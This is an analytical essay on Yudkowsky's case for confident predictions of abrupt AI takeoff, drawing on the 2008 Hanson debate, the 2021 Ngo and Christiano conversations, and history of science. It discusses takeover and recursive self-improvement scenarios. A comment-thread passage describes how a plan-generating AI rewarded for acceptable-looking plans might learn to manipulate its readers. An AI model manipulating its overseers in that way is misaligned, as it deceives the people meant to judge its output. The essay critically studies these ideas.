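# Deep knowledge and surface trends: Yudkowsky's case for confident predictions about AI takeoff

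## What did Yudkowsky mean by deep and shallow knowledge?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it is called "fast" or "slow" depending on how abrupt the change is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects a fast takeoff and has long held that people who forecast takeoff by extending past trends rely on the wrong kind of evidence. In his view, a theory of underlying causes can justify confidence about the eventual outcome of advanced AI even when it gives almost no guidance about the next few years.

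Deep knowledge is a compact causal understanding that explains many cases and rules out many possibilities. Shallow knowledge is a pattern, trend or likeness that someone uses without a model of what produces it. Yudkowsky worked out the idea in 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. It came up again in 2021, in a series of long text conversations that MIRI hosted on Discord and published as transcripts. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, opened the series with Yudkowsky on 5 September and was less sure than him that controlling advanced AI would be so hard. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback and who expects progress to speed up gradually, took part later. Both found it difficult to see why Yudkowsky was so confident. Adam Shimi, another researcher in the field, tried that year to reconstruct the reasons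 from Yudkowsky's writings, and supplied the term "deep knowledge".

### The 2008 exchange

Hanson began with economic history. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article for IEEE Spectrum, he estimated that the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every quarter of a million years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming populations did. If another transition brought a similar jump, Hanson wrote, the world economy would double in a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, both longer than the published figures.) One way of counting the doublings in each era implied that the transition was already overdue, while another implied that it would come by around 2075.

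Hanson did offer causes. He argued that human time and attention are the economy's scarcest input, so only something that replaced or greatly improved labour could speed up the whole economy. He expected machine intelligence to do that, most likely through software emulations of scanned human brains, because firms could copy emulated workers far faster than families can raise and educate children.

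Yudkowsky first addressed this in an essay of 22 June 2008. *Seq Rerun Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (MinibearRex, 2012) summarizes the essay's argument that two things can look alike without working alike. Yudkowsky argued that a computer chip adds because its makers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because its beads of solder look a little like the beads of an abacus. By the same reasoning, nobody should expect a neural network to think merely because it is parallel and interconnected like a brain. This example is less convincing now that the most capable AI systems are neural networks. Yudkowsky was right that the resemblance proved nothing, but it pointed in a useful direction before anyone had a causal explanation, which is a reason to give shallow evidence some weight.

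In November, Yudkowsky made the idea more precise in "The Weak Inside View", writing that reasoning starts to look "surface" when it extends a pattern across a change in whatever produces the pattern. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Human engineers are the causal generator of that trend, and its pace presumably has something to do with how fast they think. Someone who extends the trend past the arrival of superintelligent AI, when machines would do the engineering, assumes that it will stay the same after its generator has changed. Extending it from 2008 to 2015 is different because the same sort of people would be designing the chips throughout, and Yudkowsky said he would not bet against anyone who did that.

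So the same graph can be good evidence on one question and poor evidence on another. "Shallow" describes a way of using a trend, which becomes riskier the more the conditions behind the trend change.

Five years later, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gave the argument some mathematics. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months while human researchers do the work, and then let the researchers run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months and the third 4.5, and the whole infinite series adds up to 36 months. In continuous form, let *s* be the researchers' own working time and let computing speed grow as e^*s*. For human researchers working time is just clock time, so speed grows exponentially. Researchers who run on their own chips accumulate working time at the speed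 of the chips:

d*s*/d*t* = e^*s*, which gives *s* = −ln(*c* − *t*) and a speed of 1/(*c* − *t*).

Here *c* is a constant that depends on the starting point. As *t* approaches *c*, speed rises without limit.

Yudkowsky meant this only to show the direction of change, not as a forecast, since physical limits would intervene and the true curve might have a different shape. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be odd if such minds still needed a year and a half to design the next generation of chips.

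This argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect but much weaker about its size, because faster thought does not by itself speed up factories or physical experiments, and thinking may be only part of what sets the pace. The engineers were also never a constant, since they already design chips with the help of earlier chips, as Yudkowsky mentions in a footnote. The historical trend therefore includes some of the feedback that the argument treats as new.

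Shimi explains the distinction with the example of a diner who has ordered the same dish at a restaurant twenty times and found it excellent every time. It will probably be excellent next time too, if nothing in the kitchen has changed. But the cook may have left, or the restaurant may have switched suppliers, and a diner who does not know what makes the dish good cannot tell which of these changes matters. The past dinners stop being a guide once something that matters has changed, and the diner cannot tell from them when that has happened. Someone who knew that the seasoning was responsible could make a fair guess even under a new cook, but the guess would rest mostly on that knowledge rather than on the twenty dinners.

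### Three kinds of problem

In "The Weak Inside View," Yudkowsky matches the method to the problem, and he never proposed that causal reasoning should always replace trends. When every part of a problem is precisely predictable, people can calculate an outcome nobody has seen before, as engineers did when they plotted the path of the first moon rocket. Yudkowsky calls this the strong inside view.

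Many other problems resemble a large number of past cases, and the best method for these is the outside view, which forecasts from the record of similar cases without modelling the details of the new one. The standard evidence comes from experiments on planning. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture this year's shopping step by step. Picturing more detail makes their estimates more optimistic and less accurate.

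Yudkowsky thinks the outside view also fails for new kinds of problems, where the underlying causes have changed. That leaves the weak inside view, which means picturing the causal process and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only when the support strongly favors one side. For example, it might support the conclusion that things should speed up, but not that the doubling time will halve.

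The method leaves open who decides that a problem is new in kind. Hanson put AI in a series with farming and industry, while Yudkowsky thought that only the origin of life was an event of comparable size. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that one sign a forecaster is comparing events that are too different is that everyone proposes a different "obvious" set of precedents. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose economic transitions, and an online commentator chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true. This disagreement is a weakness of the outside view in such cases. Yudkowsky conceded that people also disagree about which causal model is obvious, but he thought he had some idea how to check rival models for simplicity and fit with the evidence.

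Yudkowsky's own best example shows a trend breaking, but it does not show anyone using the weak inside view to predict the break. Before the first self-copying molecule, nothing in the universe had accumulated improvements, and no one could have predicted squirrels by extrapolating from stars and rocks. But Yudkowsky did not claim that he would have foreseen them either. He also tried to think of a historical case in which the two methods had clashed, and could not.

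*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* discusses a closer precedent from economics, the Phillips curve, which showed that unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher. This suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by tolerating more inflation. But the data came from a period when the US Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down, and employers and workers had formed their expectations accordingly. Once the Federal Reserve gave up that aim to push unemployment lower, people came to expect continuing inflation and allowed for it in their decisions. The curve shifted, and by the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment.

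In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas drew the general lesson, now known as the Lucas critique, that a relation which holds under one policy may not hold under another, because the first policy helped to produce it. To predict the effect of a change in policy, an economist has to model the things the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the technology available to them. In Yudkowsky's analogy, the historical growth curves are like the Phillips curve, and the arrival of machine researchers is like the change of policy.

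The Lucas critique is a good parallel to the Moore's law argument and gives it a respected precedent. But the summary of Lucas that Yudkowsky quotes recommends models of deeper causes provided they can account for the regularities people have already observed. The critique explains why a curve may break, but it doesn't justify any particular replacement.

### Hanson's objection

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, his reply of 19 November 2008, Hanson rejected the choice between surface likeness and inner workings. He pointed out that every comparison keeps some features and drops others, and that its purpose determines which ones matter. If a hammer and a mask have similar texture and colour, the likeness is superficial to someone working out how hard the hammer is to carry in a tool kit, but central to someone choosing wall art. On this account, no feature is deep in itself, and an abstraction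 should be judged by whether it suits the job. Hanson relied on abstractions from the study of economic growth that thousands of researchers had tried out over decades, while Yudkowsky's were his own and had no such history.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that one must still ask where an abstraction comes from. An observer can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people who drank it died. A biochemist who has never seen a poisoning can predict it from the way a compound in the plant disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle. Anyone who groups farming, industry and self-improving AI together already assumes that they work alike in the respects that matter, and Yudkowsky wanted to see the causal reasoning behind the grouping.

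This is a fair demand, and so was Hanson's that Yudkowsky's theory have testable consequences. In June he had tried to draw some from it. The theory describes history in terms of optimization, the search for rare good designs in a large space of possible ones, and gives special weight to changes in the search process itself, such as the invention of sex or science. Hanson reasoned that the largest jumps in growth should coincide with such changes, and found that they did not. The transitions to humans, farming and industry seemed to him similar in size, and he thought it implausible that writing had caused farming.

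Yudkowsky answered that growth rates were the wrong thing to measure. A new breed of wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy may be a better design and still leave fewer wolves alive, because the supply of prey is fixed. Many steps separate the quality of a search from anything that shows up in fossils or population figures. Hanson replied that if the abstractions could not usefully connect to the historical record, he hoped they could connect to other data. Otherwise he could not see how anyone could have much confidence in them.

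Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about trends than the exchange suggests. Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth eras would fail to continue. He also thought they agreed that long-run trends are only weak evidence about the future. They disagreed much more about one scenario, in which a single hand-coded AI goes suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

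### Ruling things out without forecasting details

When asked for data, Yudkowsky replied that the need for it depends on how demanding a prediction the theory has to support. Forecasting the doubling time of an economy requires a close fit to the numbers, but knowing whether there are rabbit fossils in Precambrian rock does not. Evolutionary theory rules out such fossils because rabbits have a long line of ancestors that had not yet lived, but a biologist looking at Precambrian life could not have used the theory to predict that rabbits would evolve.

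Yudkowsky's recurring comparison is with the perpetual motion machine. If an inventor proposes an arrangement of wheels and magnets that will supposedly turn for ever and do useful work, a physicist can reject it without examining its parts, because energy is conserved and any real machine loses some of it to friction and heat. The physicist might still not know how long the wheels will turn or which bearing will wear out first. Rearranging the magnets doesn't help, and to be taken seriously the inventor has to explain how the machine gets round the law. Shimi thinks ruling out proposals in this way is the main use of deep knowledge, and that it explains why Yudkowsky spends so much more time on why proposals must fail than on what will happen next.

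This kind of negative knowledge can still yield a positive answer, because when a theory rules out every possibility but one, the remaining one becomes more likely. Yudkowsky reached his view of takeoff partly in this way. He argued that the record of evolution and technology contradicts most growth curves on which self-improving AI would level off early. Even so, he wrote in 2013 that a reasonable grasp of the subject should yield only a few yes-or-no answers. One of them was yes to "FOOM", slang for a sudden, runaway increase in AI's ability, but he gave no rate for it.

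Yudkowsky took the comparison with physics only so far. In the second conversation with Ngo, he said that if this were a matter of thermodynamics there would be no debate, and that without a detailed formal theory backed by correct advance predictions, he speaks less firmly and stays on the lookout for a miracle. In the first conversation, he had told Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out "very very little". He thought people could build a safe superintelligence if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but he considered it hopeless to try to get certain dangerous steps right at the first attempt, with present knowledge and in the time available. No conservation law covers that judgement, which concerns human competence and deadlines as well as the nature of minds.

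The most recent version comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which separates "easy calls" about the future from "hard calls". Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, counts this passage from the introduction among the book's strongest. One of its examples is that nobody can name the winning lottery numbers, but it is safe to say that a given ticket will lose. According to the extracts in *Book Review If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider it relatively easy to see that physics permits some technology and that somebody will eventually build it, but much harder to say when. They write that they do not know what the headlines about AI will be in two years or in ten, but they think that what happens to everyone if superintelligence arrives any time soon "can, with enough background knowledge and careful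 reasoning, be an easy call".

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents the prediction in much the same way, as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. The argument has kept the same form since 2008, but its conclusion is now far more serious. The argument about Moore's law concluded that faster engineers would make faster progress, which few people would dispute, whereas the book concludes that everyone will die. The book's reviewer agrees with most of the reasoning but would say only that everyone will probably die.

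The examples also have support that the conclusion lacks. A lottery's odds follow from rules that anyone can read, and its past draws confirm them. Physicists have tested the conservation of energy in many settings. Nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, so how easy the call is depends on how good the background theory is.

### Two senses of "deep"

In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky used "deep" in two senses, which Shimi separated after Yudkowsky commented on a draft. Deep knowledge is a theory that people have, together with the habits of reasoning that go with it. Deep cognition is a property that Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced AI to have. Shimi mostly left deep cognition aside, saying that he did not understand it well enough to explain it.

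Much of the conversation with Ngo is about deep cognition. Ngo suggested that an AI trained only to prove theorems might far surpass human mathematicians without acquiring goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was overestimating how separable such abilities are. Nobody can train a system to drive red cars superbly without also giving it the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common, and he believed that mathematics and practical scheming share more than outsiders realise. He allowed for exceptions such as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, which seemed to him to work mostly by combining a vast number of memorized shallow patterns. He thought such a machine might even prove a famous conjecture by sheer breadth of memory and search.

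"Shallow" in that last case describes how a machine works, not how well anyone understands it. A laboratory could build a deeply thinking machine by trial and error, with no deep theory of it. The two senses are connected because much of the deep knowledge Yudkowsky claims is a theory of what deep cognition must be like. When Ngo proposed discussing what doing science and taking over the world have in common, Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining it to anyone. He instead argued more generally that a person who does not know about a shared structure will predictably underestimate how much two abilities overlap. That argument has force only if the structure Ngo had asked about exists.

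## How can anyone tell that a theory is deep?

Yudkowsky's theory of minds might be deep, or it might only seem deep to him. Shimi's reconstruction suggests a way to tell which. Shimi set out to interpret Yudkowsky rather than criticise him, and looked for the strongest reading the essays would support, so his account does not show that the view is correct.

On Shimi's reading, deep knowledge compresses "what sort of hypothesis ends up being right". It is a simple principle from which someone could work out most of what a field already knows without adding special assumptions. One of his examples is the principle of least action, which physicists can use to derive the equations of motion in many branches of physics. Moore's law is also brief, but it describes only one curve.

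Yudkowsky tests his understanding of an idea by imagining that he has forgotten it and asking whether he could work it out again. He thinks he could prove Pythagoras' theorem again if he forgot every proof. He is less sure that he would notice there was a theorem to prove if he forgot the theorem too.

A good principle also reduces the number of hypotheses worth considering, and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that this narrowing is much of the work of discovery. Suppose a million hypotheses are equally likely at first. To raise one of them to a probability of 10%, the evidence has to multiply its odds by about 111,000. Raising it from 10% to 80% takes a further factor of only 36. A scientist whose guess deserves a probability of 10% has therefore done most of the work before the deciding experiment. But anyone can pick one hypothesis out of a million and announce it, as Shimi points out, and an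 onlooker cannot tell from the announcement how much work went into it.

### Einstein and Mercury

*Einstein's Speed* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses general relativity as its main example. It describes Einstein studying the known laws of physics, forming an idea of what such laws look like, and working out what a law of gravity should be. For instance, Einstein thought that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell whether the room was accelerating or the rest of the universe was accelerating the other way. The deep knowledge here is Einstein's sense of what a physical law looks like, rather than general relativity itself. Shimi says he misunderstood this at first.

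Yudkowsky wrote that Einstein used Mercury's orbit only to verify his answer, and that he made no mistakes along the way that took further experimental evidence to correct. A commenter on Shimi's essay disagreed, citing the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The commenter wrote that Einstein had spent over a year on a wrong path, and that his failure to get Mercury's orbit right was one of the things that brought him back. Aaronson had made this point in a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's essay, and the next commenter there accepted the correction.

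The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit. The pull of the other planets explains more than 500 arcseconds of this shift per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In Einstein's day that left a gap of 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe how he tried to close it. In June 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated the shift from a draft theory of gravity. They first got 1,821 arcseconds, because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy and the formula squares its mass. The correct figure for the draft theory was 18. The draft theory and general relativity give these extra shifts per orbit:

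Draft theory: 1.25π × *A* / (*a*(1 − *e*²))

General relativity: 3π × *A* / (*a*(1 − *e*²))

Here *A* is proportional to the Sun's mass, *a* is half the orbit's longest diameter and *e* measures how elongated the orbit is. The draft theory gives 5/12 of the shift that general relativity gives, or 18 arcseconds per century instead of 43.

Einstein kept quiet about the 18 and worked on the draft theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn think this was reasonable, since a theory that explains less than half of a gap is disappointing but not refuted.

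A different calculation seems to have done more to change Einstein's mind. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein, 2022) explains that he wanted his equations to hold in a rotating frame of reference. He checked this in 1913 but made several mistakes, including a wrong sign, and got the answer he was hoping for. Besso apparently warned him that August. When Einstein redid the calculation in the autumn of 1915, the equations failed, and he concluded that his Mercury result had the same fault. Weinstein thinks the link between the two problems led him to give up the draft theory. That November he listed the 18 arcseconds among his reasons, and his new equations gave 43.

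Yudkowsky was wrong that Einstein's chain of reasoning was flawless, and Mercury did play a part in correcting it. But the Mercury figure had not changed Einstein's mind for two years, and he finally changed it mainly because a theoretical check failed. That fits Yudkowsky's account of how Einstein searched, but not his account of how reliable the search was.

Shimi replied that Yudkowsky probably overstated the case, but that the search space had still shrunk enormously, since Einstein could not otherwise have found the right theory among millions by checking a couple of numbers. This is a good answer about Einstein, but it would not have helped an observer at the time. In the spring of 1915, after the mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita had criticised the draft theory, Einstein told him that he was more convinced of it than ever. The draft's equations were wrong, and anyone who relied on Einstein's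 feel for physical law would have accepted them.

Physicists can also check many theories against existing observations. The same commenter noted that no new experiment is needed to reject a theory of gravity in which objects fall away from each other, and that AI safety has no comparable checks. Yudkowsky himself warned that people remember the scientists who reached the truth first on little evidence, but that armchair reasoning has often failed.

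### The demand for predictions

Expected utility theory was the theory Yudkowsky most wanted Ngo to see as deep. It ranks options by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. One argument for it is that people whose choices don't fit any such ranking can be led into trades that cost them money for nothing.

Suppose a woman has $30 and an apple. She will pay $1 to swap an apple for a pear, $1 to swap a pear for a plum, and $1 to swap a plum for an apple. After three trades she has her apple back and $27, and after thirty she has the apple and no money. No set of values fits her choices, because the pear would have to be worth more than the apple, the plum more than the pear, and the apple more than the plum. Yudkowsky thinks a mind that fails to weigh possible futures by numerical probabilities will lose money too.

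The example shows why consistent choices are useful, but it does not show that evolution or training will produce a mind that makes them, or what such a mind will want.

Yudkowsky connects the theory with consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their outcomes. He sees both in minds that never think in those terms. When Ngo brought up the instinct not to kill, which people don't usually experience as a means to anything, Yudkowsky answered that people are bad at seeing the consequentialist structure of their own minds. He may be right, but the answer makes the theory harder to test on people, because someone who doesn't seem to be pursuing an outcome may be doing so without knowing it.

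In a discussion with Ngo on 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky said that Ngo would need to do homework exercises to understand utility as he did, but that he did not know how to set them. One exercise might be to take a few dozen agents whose choices seem to violate utility theory and work out how to drain each of them of money. Ngo asked whether economists' successful predictions were important evidence. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because human brains that evolved for life on the savanna had got people to the Moon.

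Ngo said he was asking for successful predictions. Yudkowsky replied that there are few, because people have usually already reached a deep theory's conclusions for shallower reasons. Evolutionary psychology, for example, implies that humans will enjoy sex. Yudkowsky argued that no other theory of the mind specifically implies this, though a critic will call it common sense. If the theory were false, organisms might just as well have evolved to want to roll down hills.

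Ngo agreed that most implications of a deep theory would already be known. But people had also drawn new predictions from evolution, and he expected the same of expected utility theory if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky then predicted that if developers train an AI system until it solves many new problems, it will tend to put weights on outcomes and on the paths that lead to them, and use both to divide limited resources among competing plans. Ngo wanted a prediction that had already come true. Yudkowsky offered the predictions that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it.

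Ngo said that any theory can fit what people already know. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that theories do not fit the past equally well if people derive their consequences correctly. Ngo answered that they were arguing about exactly whether Yudkowsky had derived his own conclusions correctly. Einstein's wrong sign shows that someone can start from good principles and still draw a false conclusion from them.

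Yudkowsky's best reply was that there are only two major cases of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans. He argued that people can either reason as carefully as possible about what each theory implies for those two, or profess humility while relying on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought that having so few cases made it stranger that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about either. He also pointed out that people have often overrated a theory because it fits the existing data beautifully, and that advance predictions are the main protection against this.

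In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any advance predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied, "Not especially that come to mind", and added that his model didn't lead him to expect to know such things.

### Can old evidence count?

Philosophers of science have argued about this for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the older definitions, in which a theory predicts a fact if nobody had verified that fact when the theory was built, and otherwise accommodates it. Predictivism is the view that a theory gets stronger support from the facts it predicts than from those it accommodates.

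The simplest version of probability theory is even harsher on old evidence. If *T* is a theory and *e* a fact, then

P(*T* given *e*) = P(*T*) × P(*e* given *T*) / P(*e*).

If scientists are already certain of *e*, then P(*e*) and P(*e* given *T*) both equal 1, so the probability of the theory does not change. The philosopher Clark Glymour, whose argument Weinstein reviews, thought it absurd that old evidence could never support a new theory. The standard counterexample is the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century before general relativity. According to the philosopher Worrall, all serious commentators think it supports the theory at least as strongly as any new prediction did.

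Ngo was therefore right to accept that fitting old data is important evidence. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, identifies a better question than whether a fact was new: whether scientists used it to construct the theory. Einstein had hoped since 1907 to explain Mercury's orbit, but his final equations contained nothing he could adjust to produce 43 arcseconds.

Expected utility theory does less well by this standard. Its developers were thinking about how people choose, or ought to choose, so they started from the fact that people want some things more than others. Explaining a fact they didn't have in mind would count more in the theory's favor.

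### Bacteria and metaphors

In the comments on the dialogue, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who relies heavily on the same style of reasoning, suggested such a fact. Bacteria can often turn substance A into substance B and B back into A. A cell that did both at once would burn energy and end up where it started, like the woman with the apple. Wentworth predicted that a cell will suppress one of the two reactions, depending on which substance is more plentiful. More generally, biologists should be able to give every substance a value such that cells suppress any reaction whose products are worth less than its ingredients. If the ingredients are worth 10 and the products 8, the cell should suppress the reaction.

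Wentworth had seen no experimental results on this, so he counted it as an advance prediction. He expected exceptions, because cells also spend energy on things the simple model leaves out, such as responding quickly to change. Shimi worried that allowing exceptions made the theory impossible to refute. Wentworth answered that biologists who looked into an exception should find some benefit they had overlooked, and that finding none would be a very big strike against the theory. Ngo called the example very useful and wanted more like it.

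It is a real test, but a success would prove less than Yudkowsky needs. Biologists would expect natural selection to reduce waste even if they had never heard of expected utility. Wentworth also distinguished consistent trade-offs from consequentialism and thought that a system could have either without much of the other. A bacterium that wasted little would be evidence of consistent trade-offs, but Yudkowsky's fears about AI depend on consequentialism.

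Yudkowsky objected to the way Ngo had framed the question. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers used it to find Neptune. Probability theory is a tool for reasoning, so it makes little sense to ask for a comparable discovery. When someone applies such a tool, he argued, the right question is how they know that the thing they are applying it to closely resembles the abstraction. He thought a proper explanation would take a series of essays, which he had no time to write.

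Ngo accepted part of this but first wanted to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to apply at all. He considered expected utility well defined in limited artificial settings, but outside them he could not tell whether Yudkowsky had a precise abstraction or an evocative metaphor. Money flows and markets can be turbulent, but that doesn't make fluid dynamics a theory of the economy. Ngo thought advance predictions, like the bets Christiano wanted, helped separate a theory's real consequences from stories people make up afterwards.

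Another commenter thought that a critic should have to find a specific way in which AI doesn't fit the theory. Ngo replied that this would also oblige people to accept deep theories linking AI to capitalism, symbolic logic or ethics until somebody refuted each one. He didn't object to Yudkowsky trusting his own intuitions, but he asked what other people should believe when they don't have time to absorb and evaluate them. This seems to me the strongest point on either side, because Yudkowsky's defence of his confidence doesn't give anyone else a reason to share it.

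### "Trust me"

A commenter on Shimi's essay made the outsider's complaint more bluntly, saying that Yudkowsky kept telling people that they could not understand until they had done the homework, and that he had done it but could not tell them what it was. The commenter thought this amounted to "Trust me", and described science as publishing the homework so that other people can look for flaws in it.

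Shimi admitted that he had reacted the same way, which was why he had reread so much of Yudkowsky's work. He had found discussions of deep knowledge throughout the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, and concluded that Yudkowsky was sincerely trying to explain something difficult. He also thought that outsiders could check Yudkowsky's claims. They would have to identify the successful hypotheses that Yudkowsky claims to have compressed, see whether they could derive them again from his principle, and then see whether the principle rules out much when applied to other problems. Shimi agreed that this is a lot of work, but that does not make the check impossible.

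One commenter found several of Yudkowsky's arguments shallow by his own standard. Yudkowsky had argued, for example, that an AI that only produces plans is dangerous because it is one line of code away from carrying them out. The commenter compared this to saying that a loaded gun is one trigger pull away from killing someone, and said that a causal model of a gun would instead explain which operations are deadly and why.

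Other commenters then supplied some of the missing causes. If developers reward plans that sound effective, the AI may produce effective plans that nobody would want to carry out. Rewarding only plans that look acceptable encourages it to manipulate whoever reads them. The critic still thought there might be solutions, but he called these concerns legitimate and said they were the kind of deep argument he found more persuasive. The exchange supports a defender's earlier point that a shallow presentation need not mean shallow ideas. It also shows that people can sometimes state the deeper reasons, and that doing so helps to persuade a sceptic.

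### What an outsider could check

Rederiving known results, as Shimi proposes, can expose a theory that explains nothing. It is less useful for identifying a true theory, because people who already know the answers can easily steer towards them. A fairer test would ask several people who have learned the principle to write down separately which of a set of new proposals must fail, and why. If they disagreed, or if only Yudkowsky could get the right answers, the knowledge would lie in his personal judgement and not in a principle that others can use.

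Outsiders can also see how people's views of a theory change as they learn more. In the later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky suggested that learning specifics about a subject often moves people in a direction they could have foreseen. Ngo said that in one case the specifics had moved him away from Yudkowsky's view. He had found it fairly compelling that AI would advance suddenly, as humans did by evolutionary standards, until he looked into the role of culture. Yudkowsky answered that AI has the advantage of running on more and more hardware, but admitted that he wasn't sure how to turn this into a general argument. One person's change of mind is weak evidence, but a principle looks weaker if people find it less convincing once they know the details.

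A track record would be more informative. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky advised people to practise reasoning from little evidence on questions where they would later find out whether they were right, and suggested prediction markets. Outsiders could judge him in the same way. He would not need to forecast dates or growth rates, because a claim that something cannot happen is also a prediction if it is clear enough for events to prove it wrong.

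His 2021 prediction about how capable AI will weigh outcomes is another candidate, now that AI systems solve many problems that are new to them. Researchers could offer a system hundreds of choices and look for loops like the one that cost the woman her $30. If the loops became rarer as systems grew more capable, that would support expected utility theory as a description of capable minds. Researchers would have to test separately whether those systems pursue goals beyond the tasks people give them.

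## Does deep knowledge support a confident forecast of abrupt takeoff?

Yudkowsky's case for an abrupt takeoff in the 2021 conversations comes down to four premises:

- A trend lasts only as long as the causes that produce it.
- Once AI systems do AI research, the causes behind past progress will have changed.
- A modest change from ape brains to human brains brought an enormous gain in ability.
- Feedback loops have thresholds, so a small change in a system can make a huge difference to what comes out of it.

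He concludes that AI will probably go from limited to overwhelming in a short time.

The premises about trends and their causes show only that past progress may stop being a guide to future progress. Once the causes change, progress could slow down, for example because each discovery makes the next one harder to find, or it could speed up over thirty years. The Moore's law argument gave a direction only because it assumed faster researchers. Yudkowsky's forecast of the direction and speed of the break therefore depends on his claims about thresholds and apes.

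### Thresholds

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano argued that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay on 14 September, and Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops do not work so gently. His example was a nuclear pile, where each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. The multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Over 10,000 generations, a small difference in this factor has a very large effect:

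1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

In the first case the reaction has grown by a factor of 22,000, and in the second it has almost died out. By analogy, an AI will eventually stop improving if each improvement leads to slightly less than one further improvement, and will keep improving if each leads to slightly more than one.

The example shows that a small difference in a cause can decide the outcome, but it leaves out how long a generation lasts. At a factor of 1.001, the reaction needs 693 generations to double. In a nuclear pile that can take very little time, but if each generation were a week-long experiment, it would take 13 years. When the factor passes 1, output stops shrinking and begins to grow slowly, without a jump. How abrupt the growth becomes depends on how fast the factor keeps rising and whether it stays high once researchers have made the easy discoveries.

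Yudkowsky based his estimate of the pace of takeoff on human history. People went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI in 10,000 years, which is a very short time in evolution. He suggested that the equivalent gap for AI might be a month, or even an hour. This assumes that evolutionary time is the right comparison, since the same change was very slow relative to a human lifetime.

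In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, the blogger Scott Alexander found the nuclear comparison confusing because any AI that can consistently improve itself is in some sense above the threshold. He imagined that Elon Musk could edit his own brain and took a year to raise his IQ by one point. The second point might take longer, because Musk had already found the easiest improvement, or less time, because he was now slightly cleverer. An intelligence explosion requires the added intelligence to speed up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it, and the nuclear comparison doesn't show that this will happen.

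### Christiano's model

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the time, output was doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four would mean growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff is very fast by ordinary standards. AI Impacts compares the definition with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale, on which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Much of what Christiano calls slow would count as moderate on that scale. According to Alexander, Christiano gave fast takeoff a probability of about a third.

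The definition is an imperfect test of smoothness. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* contains a simple model in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to tripling it, raising the total from 2 units to 4. Over the four years before that, AI output grew from 1/81 of human output to equal it, so the total roughly doubled, or more than doubled if ordinary human growth is included. Takeoff therefore barely counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the one-year doubling would come first and takeoff would count as fast, even though AI output had grown at a steady exponential rate.

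Yudkowsky disliked the definition for a different reason. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, because regulators would keep most useful AI out of the economy. An AI that can design a vaccine in an hour adds little to output if approval takes years. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and computing hardware had plenty of room to grow. Their disagreement was partly about regulation, which has little to do with how suddenly AI itself improves.

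Christiano's account of research bears more directly on that. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion a week later, and Christiano described a case in which AI can fully replace human researchers. While humans lead, AI output doubles every year. AI takes over when its own contribution overtakes theirs, and the next doublings take six months, three months and so on:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

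In theory, output grows without limit within a year of the takeover. Christiano called this the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible. He thought it fairly unlikely because he expected people and AI together to do better than AI alone, and expected earlier systems to have already changed the economy.

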